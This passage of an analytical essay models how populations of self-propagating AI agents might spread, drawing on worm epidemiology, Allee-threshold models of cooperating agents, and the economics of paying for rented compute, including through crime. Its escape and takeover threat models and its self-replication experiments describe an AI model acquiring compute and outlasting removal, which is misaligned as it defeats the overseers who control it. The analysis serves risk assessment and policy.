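If someone noticed a Slammer outbreak at 1,000 machines, they would have 56 seconds before it reached 100,000, which is too little time to respond. With Code Red they would have about four hours, enough for experts to identify the worm and issue a warning but not for hundreds of thousands of owners to act on it. With the population that doubles every three days, they would have almost three weeks.

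The last column shows a stricter limit. To shrink the population, defenders must remove the average infected machine before it infects another. With Code Red, they would have had less than an hour per machine. With a doubling time of three days, they would have about four days, which is feasible for a well-run company but not for most households. Large organisations typically take ten days just to detect an intrusion, and in that time such a population would grow tenfold.

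*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, describes the enormous expense of finding and repairing each computer that Code Red infected in 2001, and the work that followed on detecting and containing worms by technical means. Containment in the network lets a few operators slow a worm everywhere at once. It lowers β in the equations, whereas repairing machines raises γ. But operators who add a block by hand still have to do so early in the worm's growth. To hold Slammer to 1 per cent of its final size, they would have had to act within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

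### Why large worms became rare

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004. The other four were Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Individual hackers probably wrote many of the early worms, while criminal groups or states were behind all four of the later ones.

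The list includes only worms with a published damage estimate above $800 million, and neither Johansmeyer nor Halstead and Righetti trust those estimates. Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real, because they see no reason for the degree of exaggeration in the estimates to have changed over time and because there is separate evidence that worms became harder to write. But a list selected by damage is a poor guide to how many machines criminals can quietly collect. Conficker infected about 10 million computers, and the group behind it never used them for a significant attack, apparently for fear of prosecution. More recently, the Kimwolf botnet grew to over two million devices. A population of AI agents in search of compute would resemble these more than it would resemble a worm that destroys files.

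The decline followed changes at Microsoft and other large companies, some made in direct response to worms. Most of the early worms arrived as email attachments, and by 2004 Microsoft's new filter was catching more than 90 per cent of unwanted mail. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003. In 2004, a change to the default update settings in Windows XP raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 to 90 per cent.

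In the epidemic model, cutting the unpatched share of machines from 95 to 10 per cent reduces the reproduction number of a worm that relies on a patched flaw by a factor of more than nine. A reproduction number of 5 would fall to about 0.5, and the worm would die out. This protection applies only to flaws that have a patch, which is why previously unknown flaws are so valuable to attackers.

Halstead and Righetti argue that worms are now limited by the supply of "elite exploits". They define these as attacks that give a high level of control over software running on more than 10 million systems, without the victim having to click on anything. The best evidence is what happened after a group of hackers published one such exploit, EternalBlue, in April 2017. The US National Security Agency had developed it. North Korea used it in WannaCry four weeks later, and Russia used it in NotPetya in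 June.

This is good evidence that the exploit was an important missing part, but weaker evidence that it was the only one. Anyone could use EternalBlue after the leak, but both large worms came from states. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of state-level work, compared with about two person-weeks for the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000.

WannaCry also shows how much an outcome can depend on luck. About 400 million systems had the flaw before Microsoft patched it, and the worm infected around 230,000. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher discovered a kill switch in the code that stopped the worm from encrypting files on new machines and greatly slowed its spread. NotPetya spread less than it might have because its designers confined it to the networks of organisations that used a Ukrainian accounting program, although some of those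 networks extended abroad.

### What AI may change for ordinary worms

Halstead and Righetti studied how much the risk would rise if AI removed the shortage of elite exploits. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to imagine that access to the best AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI models and that they had no safeguards.

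This assumption roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was very small, with 13 superforecasters and eight experts taking part in July and August 2025, and only four experts replying to a second round in December and January. Halstead and Righetti recruited whichever experts were easiest to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the report. The figures are useful mainly as evidence that informed people expected a several-fold increase rather than a slight or thousandfold one.

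The forecasts of when AI would reach this level have become outdated faster. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into working attacks. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a large advance in turning flaws into attacks. Halstead and Righetti did not consider their threshold met when they published, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight equivalent would meet it.

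Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the owners of affected machines install the patch, and owners have been slow to do so. Microsoft released the relevant patch 23 days before Code Red's main outbreak, 59 days before WannaCry and about six months before Slammer. All three worms spread through machines that their owners could have patched. If AI finds many more flaws, owners will have more patches to install, while attackers who study a new patch may need less time to build an attack on unpatched machines. Halstead and Righetti consider the overall effect on the balance between attack and defence uncertain and likely to change over time.

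They asked about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with unrestricted models. The median respondent in both groups expected this to lower the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. The intervals above suggest a reason for that doubt. Four months would have been long enough for Code Red and WannaCry if every owner had acted promptly, but Slammer infected many machines that were still unpatched after six months.

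### Where the models fail for an AI worm

Halstead and Righetti's estimates cover only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. They suggest that a worm directed by an AI agent, or one that combines many weaker attacks, might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, so AI could make such worms possible sooner. An AI worm would also violate some assumptions of the epidemic equations, though not all of these violations would help it.

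One assumption is that a worm has a single fixed way in, so one patch takes a machine out of S, the susceptible group, for good. An AI worm can exploit more than one weakness and learn as it goes, as Scientific American reported of the Toronto prototype. If every patch reaches 90 per cent of machines, a worm with one method can enter 10 per cent of them. A worm with ten methods can enter about 65 per cent, provided that missing one patch doesn't make a machine more likely to miss another. The real figure would be lower because machines that miss one patch do tend to miss others, but the near-tenfold gain from automatic updates would still shrink considerably.

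How long an outbreak lasts also depends on whether cleaned machines can be reinfected. Zou and colleagues rejected models that allow reinfection because a patched machine is usually immune, which was reasonable for Code Red. An agent that could find another way back into a cleaned machine would behave more like the viruses in the IBM model, which persist at a level where new infections balance removals. In the simplest version of that model, a reproduction number of 1.5 would leave a third of the machines infected indefinitely.

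The infection rate, β, would also change over time. In Anthropic's experiments, small models got better at installing models on unfamiliar hardware when they could read notes from earlier attempts. If a real population learned this way, β would rise during the outbreak, and defenders who estimated it in the first few days would underestimate later spread. Zou and colleagues warned about the opposite error.

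Other assumptions in the standard models lead them to overestimate how well an AI worm would spread. One is that any infected machine can infect others, but an agent that carries its own model needs a machine with enough memory and processing power to run it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes how the Toronto worm had to capture computing resources for its own reasoning as it spread. Suppose that each copy breaks into 20 machines before defenders remove it, but only one machine in 25 can run the model. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors on average and the population shrinks, whereas an ordinary worm that broke into the same number of machines would have a reproduction number of 20.

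A worm also takes longer to find targets when they are scarce. Code Red chose addresses at random, and Zou and colleagues calculate that it would have needed more than 2,000 attempts to find one suitable server if fewer than two million were online. If only 30,000 machines on the internet were suitable, the same method would need about 140,000 attempts to find each one. An agent could search more intelligently, but nobody has measured how much this would help on the open internet.

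Model size also limits how fast an agent can spread. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Palisade's agents installed, is 119 gigabytes and takes 2 hours and 39 minutes to download over a connection of 100 megabits per second, whether from another copy or a public download site. Slammer took a fraction of a second to transfer. Palisade's replications took 30 to 60 minutes each, which is close to Code Red's doubling time, but they did not include any search for targets. A persona would avoid the download delay but would depend on a model running elsewhere.

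## Could a larger group of agents grow when a small one would die out?

When every unit works alone, as in the first section's equation, large and small groups gain and lose units at the same rates per unit. Apart from chance, a group's size therefore has no effect on whether it grows.

Crawley and Tanaka argue that if agents get better at acquiring computers when more of them work together, the same agents could die out as a small group but multiply as a large one. A safety test on a few agents might then be misleadingly reassuring.

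### Adding cooperation to the equation

In the cooperative model, all N units work together on one attempt at a time, and p(N) is the chance that it succeeds. A success lets each unit add κ new ones on average, so the group gains κN. As before, τ is the time an attempt takes and μ is the share of units that disappear in that time. The growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

and the group breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit.

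To work out how p(N) rises with size, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases still unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ. But each extra level also multiplies the number of paths by a branching factor, B, so depth increases only with the logarithm of the work done. Combining the two, the chance of failure falls in proportion to work raised to the power −ρ/ln B. If useful work is proportional to the number of units, then

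p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a group of size N_ref, and β, which equals ρ/ln B, is the "collaboration gain". Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. The group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to break even, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group therefore removes only about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures. Reducing the failure rate from 90 to 80 per cent takes nearly five doublings, so the critical population is about 463 agents.

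The threshold depends only on the ratio of μ to κ. The table shows how fast the population would change if κ were 1 and μ were 0.2.

| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Reproduction number | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 | −10% |
| 100 | 15.6% | 0.78 | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.11 | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1.41 | +8.2% |

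Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the threshold "takeoff", but in this example the growth starts slowly. A population of 1,000 would need about 23 attempts to double, or more than five months if each attempt took a week.

These averages can mislead when the whole group makes a single joint attempt, because all the units succeed or fail together. Luck would even out over a thousand independent attempts. In the example, a joint attempt by a group of 1,000 would shrink it by a fifth about 78 per cent of the time and otherwise grow it by four-fifths. The most likely result of ten attempts is two successes, which would leave about 540 units. The average rises only because a few lucky groups become very large. For a typical group to grow, the success rate would have to be about 27.5 per cent, which takes nearly 7,800 units instead of the 463 needed for the average to grow. The difference between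 average and typical growth is smaller if each attempt adds or loses a smaller share of the group.

### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and a colleague, Bowen, reported that goldfish exposed to toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists of the time mostly studied competition, which makes animals do worse as their numbers rise. Allee's work suggested that when numbers are low, animals can do better as their numbers rise. African wild dogs, for example, hunt less successfully in small packs.

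In a weak Allee effect, a small population grows more slowly than a larger one but still grows. In a strong Allee effect, a small population shrinks and, without outside help, dies out. The population size that separates decline from growth is called the Allee threshold. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species.

An Allee threshold would help defenders if the population started small, because a few escaped agents would probably die out without intervention. It would also make a single large clean-up more useful, because a cooperative population pushed below its threshold would keep shrinking. Ordinary computer viruses, by contrast, recovered within months of the Michelangelo scare.

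The danger comes from populations that start above the threshold. A company could launch thousands of agents at once, or a group could recruit systems that were already running, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

### Detection and scarcity

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory that cannot make precise predictions, and they list its assumptions so that others can test them. The results are very sensitive to several of these assumptions because p(N) rises so slowly.

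The first assumption is that the loss rate stays the same as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the loss rate μ depend on the group's size N, to account for larger groups being easier to detect, but they do not work out the consequences. In the example with κ at 1, a small increase in the loss rate as the group grows is enough to prevent growth. If the rate were 20 per cent at 16 units and rose by 1.3 percentage points with each doubling in size, the population would shrink at every size.

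Each unit's risk of being shut down could also fall as numbers rise, because defenders have limited staff. Suppose defenders can shut down 60 units a week however many there are, and each unit, working alone, adds 0.3 units a week. The population then shrinks below 200 units and grows above 200, so there can be an Allee threshold even if the units don't cooperate.

The second assumption is that resources never run short. If they do, a cooperative population has a carrying capacity as well as a threshold. Suppose again that 30,000 machines are suitable, but κ now falls from 1 to zero as units fill them. The population then grows only when it has between about 530 and 8,300 units. With 10,000 suitable machines it cannot grow at any size, because machines become scarce before the group is large enough to benefit from cooperation. Even with unlimited resources, the population can grow only if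 κ is larger than μ. Otherwise, losses would cancel out the gains even if every attempt succeeded.

The model also assumes that a success adds units in proportion to the size of the group. This seems to be its most important and least tested assumption. If κ is 1, one success must add 463 units to a group of 463 and 10,000 to a group of 10,000. Crawley and Tanaka justify this by imagining a shared barrier that, once passed, lets every unit set up others in parallel. That is plausible for a flaw present in millions of devices, but less so for access to one company's network. If each success instead added 100 units whatever the size of the group, the conclusion would reverse. The group of 16 would grow, and the population would level off at about 73.

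Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of units fixed too, which leaves open whether units that cooperate would outbreed those that benefit without contributing.

### When more agents do not mean more useful work

Agents can duplicate each other's work, wait for each other or pass on mistakes. Crawley and Tanaka consider several ways this might affect how much useful work a group does. The table uses their example values throughout and applies their formula to the case in which work grows with the square of group size.

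| How useful work changes with group size | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| Grows with the square, because units reuse each other's discoveries | Above about 86 |
| Grows in proportion | Above about 463 |
| Grows more slowly than the group (as N^0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 units | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

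Where work levels off, the threshold exists only if β is above about 0.026. Below that, the success rate never reaches 20 per cent and every population shrinks. The last row applies only if the agents cannot avoid congestion. If they could leave some units idle or split into separate groups, their useful work would level off instead of falling.

The model also leaves out the speed gained from cooperation. A group that finishes its attempts in half the time loses roughly half as many units per attempt, so it can break even at half the success rate. In the example, this alone would let the group of 16 break even. Larger groups could therefore have an advantage even if they only solved problems that a small group could also solve.

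### Evidence from larger groups

The most direct evidence on group size comes from software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. No agent was in charge, and each chose its own part of the work and shared its findings with the others. On the five hardest tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 per cent with eight, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128.

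Zhan and colleagues also tried 1,024 agents on one of the tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc. The pass rate was 33.9 per cent with one agent, 50.9 per cent with 128 and 55.1 per cent with 1,024. A curve of the form that Crawley and Tanaka use, drawn through the first two results, predicts 56.8 per cent for 1,024 agents. This is fairly close for an eightfold extrapolation, but it is a result from only one task. The gain in speed was clearer. With 128 agents, 30 per cent of the tests had been passed by the half-hour check, while eight agents took until the 90-minute check.

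These are percentages of tests passed, whereas p(N) is the chance that a whole attempt succeeds. Rebuilding a program is also very different from acquiring someone else's computers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) provides the closest published evidence on cybersecurity, with results for one, four and 16 agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can demonstrate flaws in complex software, the headline score rose from 71.2 per cent with one agent to 74.3 per cent with four.

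Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the SEC-Bench Pro results at five settings for how long the AI model reasons, and got values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in their example unchanged, the lowest β gives a critical population of about 1,800 and the highest gives about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit those points and give very different predictions for larger groups. They treat the fits only as a check that the results do not contradict their mathematical model.

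OpenAI's published cybersecurity results cover groups of up to 16 agents, but the company has used about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The cybersecurity results don't show whether a group of 10,000 would be above a threshold size for growth, or whether today's agents have such a threshold.

Other research suggests that adding agents does not always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81 per cent improvement on financial analysis, which is easy to divide, to a 70 per cent decline on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding others tended to make results worse. Setting up a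 new unit involves both kinds of work, since agents can divide the search for opportunities but must complete the later steps in order.

However, Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. A self-propagating population gains computing power with each new unit, as the groups in the Agensh experiment did. The study is therefore good evidence that coordination has drawbacks, but weaker evidence that a growing population would stop benefiting from its size.

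In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes more broadly that extra agents mainly help with speed, and that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. The essay is about AI research and does not address Crawley and Tanaka's model. If Naam is right, the version of their model in which useful work levels off is the more realistic one, and a threshold would exist only if success levelled off above the break-even rate. Extra agents would still make work faster, which matters for a population that is constantly losing members.

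### More capable agents lower the threshold

Improving individual agents can reduce the critical population far more than improving their teamwork. If β is 0.035 and the break-even rate is 20 per cent, the critical population is about 136 when one agent alone succeeds 5 per cent of the time, about 29 at 10 per cent, and about six at 15 per cent. At 20 per cent there is no threshold, and a single agent can be expected to start a growing population.

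Recent models are already very good at breaking into networks, which is part of the task. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test network called Zero Energy, which had gone through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Solving one test network does not show that an agent could find suitable computers, set up a working successor and keep it running. But if agents became as reliable at finding computers and setting up successors, a population would no longer be safe just because it was small.

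### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI companies test for a threshold before they deploy large groups. In "ecological red teaming", testers would measure whether a group of agents could expand, and how its success at hacking or copying itself out changes with its size. They would also estimate how many new units the acquired computers could support and how quickly defenders would remove them. Earlier tests of groups, including one by Microsoft with more than a hundred agents, kept the number of agents fixed and looked for problems such as collusion.

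"Population pacing" means increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, estimating the critical population at each stage, and keeping deployments below that number. Companies would repeat the process for every new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka present this as an addition to the pacing of AI capabilities that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for in September 2026. They also want companies to make the results available for oversight.

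The basic recommendation is sound even if the model is wrong, because a company that runs 10,000 agents has little reason to rely on tests of 16. But estimating the threshold would be difficult. In the paper's example, the success rate rises from 10 per cent with 16 agents to 18 per cent with 256. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 270 joint attempts at each size, or nearly 70,000 agent runs for the larger group. The number of available machines and the speed of removal depend on the outside world, so a laboratory could only estimate them. Large tests are also risky, since the Hugging Face incident began in a test with tens of thousands of agents.

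A group's behaviour can also change while its size stays the same. Baronchelli (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, studied how many committed agents are needed to overturn a group's convention. In experiments with language-model agents, a minority too small to do this directly could sometimes do it through an intermediate convention. This threshold is for a change in behaviour, not for growth, but it means that a large group that behaved well in testing might not keep doing so.

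*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) used models from theoretical ecology to derive three indicators of risk from AI, a few months before Crawley and Tanaka's paper. No one appears to have published a measured critical population for AI agents yet. Even a good estimate would mainly help the companies that run the largest groups and are willing to limit them, because a criminal who starts agents from an open-weight model has no reason to stay below the threshold.

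## Could agents earn enough to pay for rented compute?

An AI agent that rents compute has to keep earning money or getting it from someone else. By late 2026, the best models could complete enough freelance projects in tests to cover their running costs, at least if they were paid what human freelancers charge. But in public experiments where people told agents to support themselves, the agents earned almost nothing and relied mainly on their owners' money.

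### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for a single agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

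Agents can waste a large share of the money they spend. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 models spent a client's money on data for financial decisions. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted an estimated $21 of every $100, and GPT-6 Luna wasted about $71. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once.

A population has to meet a stricter condition than a single agent, because it must also replace the units it loses. Suppose each unit earns r a week, spends c on running costs, and saves the difference until it can afford the cost F of starting another unit. With a loss rate of μ, the population grows at a weekly rate of

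g = (r − c)/F − μ

This is Crawley and Tanaka's equation for independent agents, with τ set to one week and the surplus determining how many units each unit adds. The reproduction number is (r − c)/μF, so the population grows only if r exceeds c + μF. Agents that only break even cannot replace those that are lost, so a population of them would die out at its loss rate.

Much of F is likely to be working capital, because a new unit must pay bills before its first customer pays. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents ran simulated online shops in which sales revenue was held in escrow for nine days, with a further wait for withdrawal. No agent had any cash from sales before day 15. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before those shops had received any revenue. Larger reserves made the shops safer but slowed their growth. A self-propagating agent would likewise have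 to choose between keeping money in reserve and spending it on another copy.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs an open-weight model on one rented H100, a common data-centre processor. In mid-October 2026 the price in actual transactions was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, running it all week costs about $460.

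*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real freelance projects and the prices the freelancers charged. The average was $632.60 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $22 an hour, which is eight times the rent of the processor. At that rate, an agent could be much slower than a person, or idle most of the time, and still cover its rent.

The table assumes that a new unit needs four weeks' rent ($1,841) to start and that 5 per cent of units disappear each week. Both figures are invented. The last column also assumes that a new unit earns nothing in its first four weeks.

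| Average-priced jobs a week | Income | Surplus after rent | Doubling time if new units earn at once | Doubling time if they wait four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $316 | −$144 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 1 | $633 | $172 | 16 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 2 | $1,265 | $805 | 1.8 weeks | 4.7 weeks |

With one job a week, units could not replace weekly losses above 9.4 per cent, even if they started earning immediately. The result also depends on rent. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, one average job a week would leave a surplus of $40. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists an H100 on Amazon's cloud at $5.97 an hour. At that price, the agent would lose $370 a week.

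Rent has been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that providers had sold out of every type of processor available on demand. Newer processors cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

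An agent could pay a model provider per token instead of renting a whole processor. At the November prices in *CloudGPU API Pricing*, one that reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million each week would pay about $16 a week for GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model from Z.ai. The same usage of Fable 5.2 would cost $1,000 at the standard rates on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, though Anthropic charges far less for input that the model has recently read. A population of agents could therefore afford compute in principle, but the cheapest models may not do work that anyone will buy.

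### Completed projects and paying customers

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the best available measure of whether agents could earn enough to pay for rented compute. For each project, such as a product design, animation or floor plan, an agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

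When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of projects. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

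Estimating income from these scores requires subtracting the cost of every attempt, including failures. The table multiplies the share of acceptable projects by the average project price. The launch spending limit comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, and the July limits come from the Center for AI Safety.

| Model | Acceptable projects | Spending limit per project | Income per attempt at the average price | Income per attempt at half that price |
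|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $16 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $26 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Not published | $261 | $131 |

The table includes the last column because the projects that Manus completed were low-priced. They were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the total value. Newer models may not show this pattern, since the Center for AI Safety found that they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If Fable 5.2 spent the $150 limit on each attempt, it would make $111 per attempt at the average price and lose $19 at half that price. Actual spending is often below the limit, so the best models probably now earn more than they spend on this set of projects.

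But agents in the benchmark did not have to find work, compete with other bidders or collect payment, and the benchmark excluded projects that required dealing with a client or working in a team. The freelancers who supplied the projects had each completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. A new agent would have no such record, and would struggle to build one if it disappointed nearly six in ten clients.

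An agent could try to accept only jobs it can do and deliver only good work, but AI systems are poor judges of this. An automated evaluator built by the Center for AI Safety approved 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25 per cent. At least 65 per cent of the projects it approved would therefore have disappointed a client.

Submitted work can also be mistaken for income. Volner's *How an AI Agent Earned Its First Crypto* describes an agent that started with $50 and built a "revenue pipeline" of $5,850 by entering competitions and applying for bounties. Most of a pipeline like this may never become income, because each competition has many entrants and few winners.

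### Agents told to support themselves

The most thorough public experiment is OpenLife, which ran six agents on the open internet. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe its first twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, in *OpenLife*. The agents used several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They had a fixed starting balance of $600, and an agent ended if it ran out of money. None earned enough to keep going before the balance ran out.

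The researchers then kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written and published. It was the first money any of them had earned independently, and it equaled eight hours of the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the agents were much worse at finding useful problems than at solving problems that someone gave them. An early version spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes and going back to sleep. Second, the internet offers agents few ways to earn, since websites require phone numbers and other evidence that a user is human. People had to create accounts for the agents and repair their failures, so $5 overstates what they could have earned alone.

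Smaller experiments had similar results, although most of the figures come from the people running them. Build or Die was a commercial platform that gave each agent a computer, a cryptocurrency wallet and a starting budget. Its maker wrote on the product launch site Product Hunt that 13 of the first 23 agents had died. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week, while another built 35 browser games to try to earn money. The agent the platform presents as its success story sold other bots 49 uses of its data service in 26 days, which would come to 49 cents at the advertised price of one cent per use.

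In February 2026, an agent built on Claude reported no revenue in *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026). A friend had supplied its server and about $10. Another project began with four agents sharing a wallet of about €100, and dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we’re two* reports that two remain. The wallet held about $114 in early May, but it can receive top-ups, so its balance doesn't show how much the agents earned.

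Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* used another model to imitate the internet instead of giving agents access to the real one. Neither of the two agents in the main runs earned anything. Both concluded that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do outside one.

Qu and colleagues cite a better result, from an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is less than half the weekly rent of an H100, but it would cover a model that costs a dollar an hour to run. It is unclear whether the agent could have earned as much the following week. Qu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that researchers lack good benchmarks for measuring income and costs together.

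Giving agents a cryptocurrency wallet does not change much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet lets an agent pay without anyone's approval, but its operator can still shut down the model or the computer. Wallets have also made it easier to raise money from investors. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined crypto projects that offered AI investment agents and found that most of the agents did not trade autonomously. People who bought the projects' tokens lost a combined $191.7 million, while the agents' treasuries still held more than $30 million in paper gains. Such a treasury could pay for a lot of compute, but the money would come from investors rather than from profitable work.

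All of these experiments are small, and many used models much weaker than the best now available. When OpenLife began, the highest published RLI score was about 4 per cent, a tenth of Fable 5.2's. I expect a repeat with current models would earn more, though the agents would still have to find customers.

### Competition from lawful operators

The forum essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents that can earn more than they spend will survive, then replicate, and eventually spread into every economic niche. The main objection is that this surplus may not last. Anyone can lawfully rent the same processors and run the same models, so a company can offer any work that an agent can do profitably.

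Competition would push the price of that work towards the cost of doing it. Mazeika and colleagues track this with a measure they call "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all the RLI projects when the buyer uses AI wherever it does an acceptable job for less. Clients can also run the models themselves, and if an attempt costs $150, they have little reason to pay $633 for work a model can do reliably. At $150 a job, the agent in the worked example would need more than three jobs a week just to pay its rent.

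A lawful operator also has lower replacement costs because nobody is trying to shut it down. In the worked example, it needs $460 a week per agent to pay for compute. A self-propagating population that loses 5 per cent of its agents each week needs $552 per agent, because each must also contribute $92 towards replacing those lost. If competition pushed income down to $460 per agent, the population would shrink by 5 per cent a week, even though every surviving agent could pay for its compute.

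Prices do not fall to cost immediately, and some customers will keep paying extra for convenience or for a supplier they trust. But customers tend to trust a business with a name, a contract and a refund policy. A population of unauthorised agents would probably do best in new or obscure kinds of work that companies had not yet noticed, and would have to keep finding more such work.

### Lower margins and crime

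Agents could accept lower margins than people do and undercut human-owned companies, because they need no salary and might pay no tax. This advantage may be small, however. If one person earning $2,000 a week supervises 100 agents, the salary adds $20 to the weekly cost of each, much less than the $92 that the population must spend on replacements. Lawful operators would spend more on salaries if their agents needed close supervision, but such agents would also be less likely to survive by themselves.

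Agents could also turn to crime, where they would not compete with lawful companies. How much money cybercrime brings in is uncertain. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put illegal transactions at $5 billion to $20 billion a year in 2023. If about a third of cybercrime income passes through cryptocurrency, the worldwide total would be $15 billion to $60 billion. The one-third share is a guess, but a rough extrapolation from British losses gives about $30 billion, which is within that range. Claims that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year have no published method behind them and deserve little weight.

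At $552 a week for each unit, criminal income of $15 billion to $60 billion a year would support between about 520,000 and 2.1 million units. Agents could not take all of it, because they would be competing with existing criminals, who can also use AI. Crime would also give police and payment companies more reason to look for the agents, which would raise the loss rate. Still, 1 per cent of the total would support thousands of units, so criminal income could matter even if lawful income did not.

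### How large a paying population could become

The carrying capacity of a population that rents all its compute is roughly the total income it can earn divided by the income each unit needs. In the worked example, $100 million a year would support about 3,500 units. A million units would need almost $29 billion a year. If weekly losses were 20 per cent instead of 5, each unit would need $829 a week, and $100 million a year would support only about 2,300.

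With cheaper models, a unit could do saleable work on a few dollars' worth of tokens a week, and the same revenue could support many more units. But lawful competitors would have the same savings, so prices would tend to fall too. Lower prices could increase demand, but the agents would still have to win a share of it.

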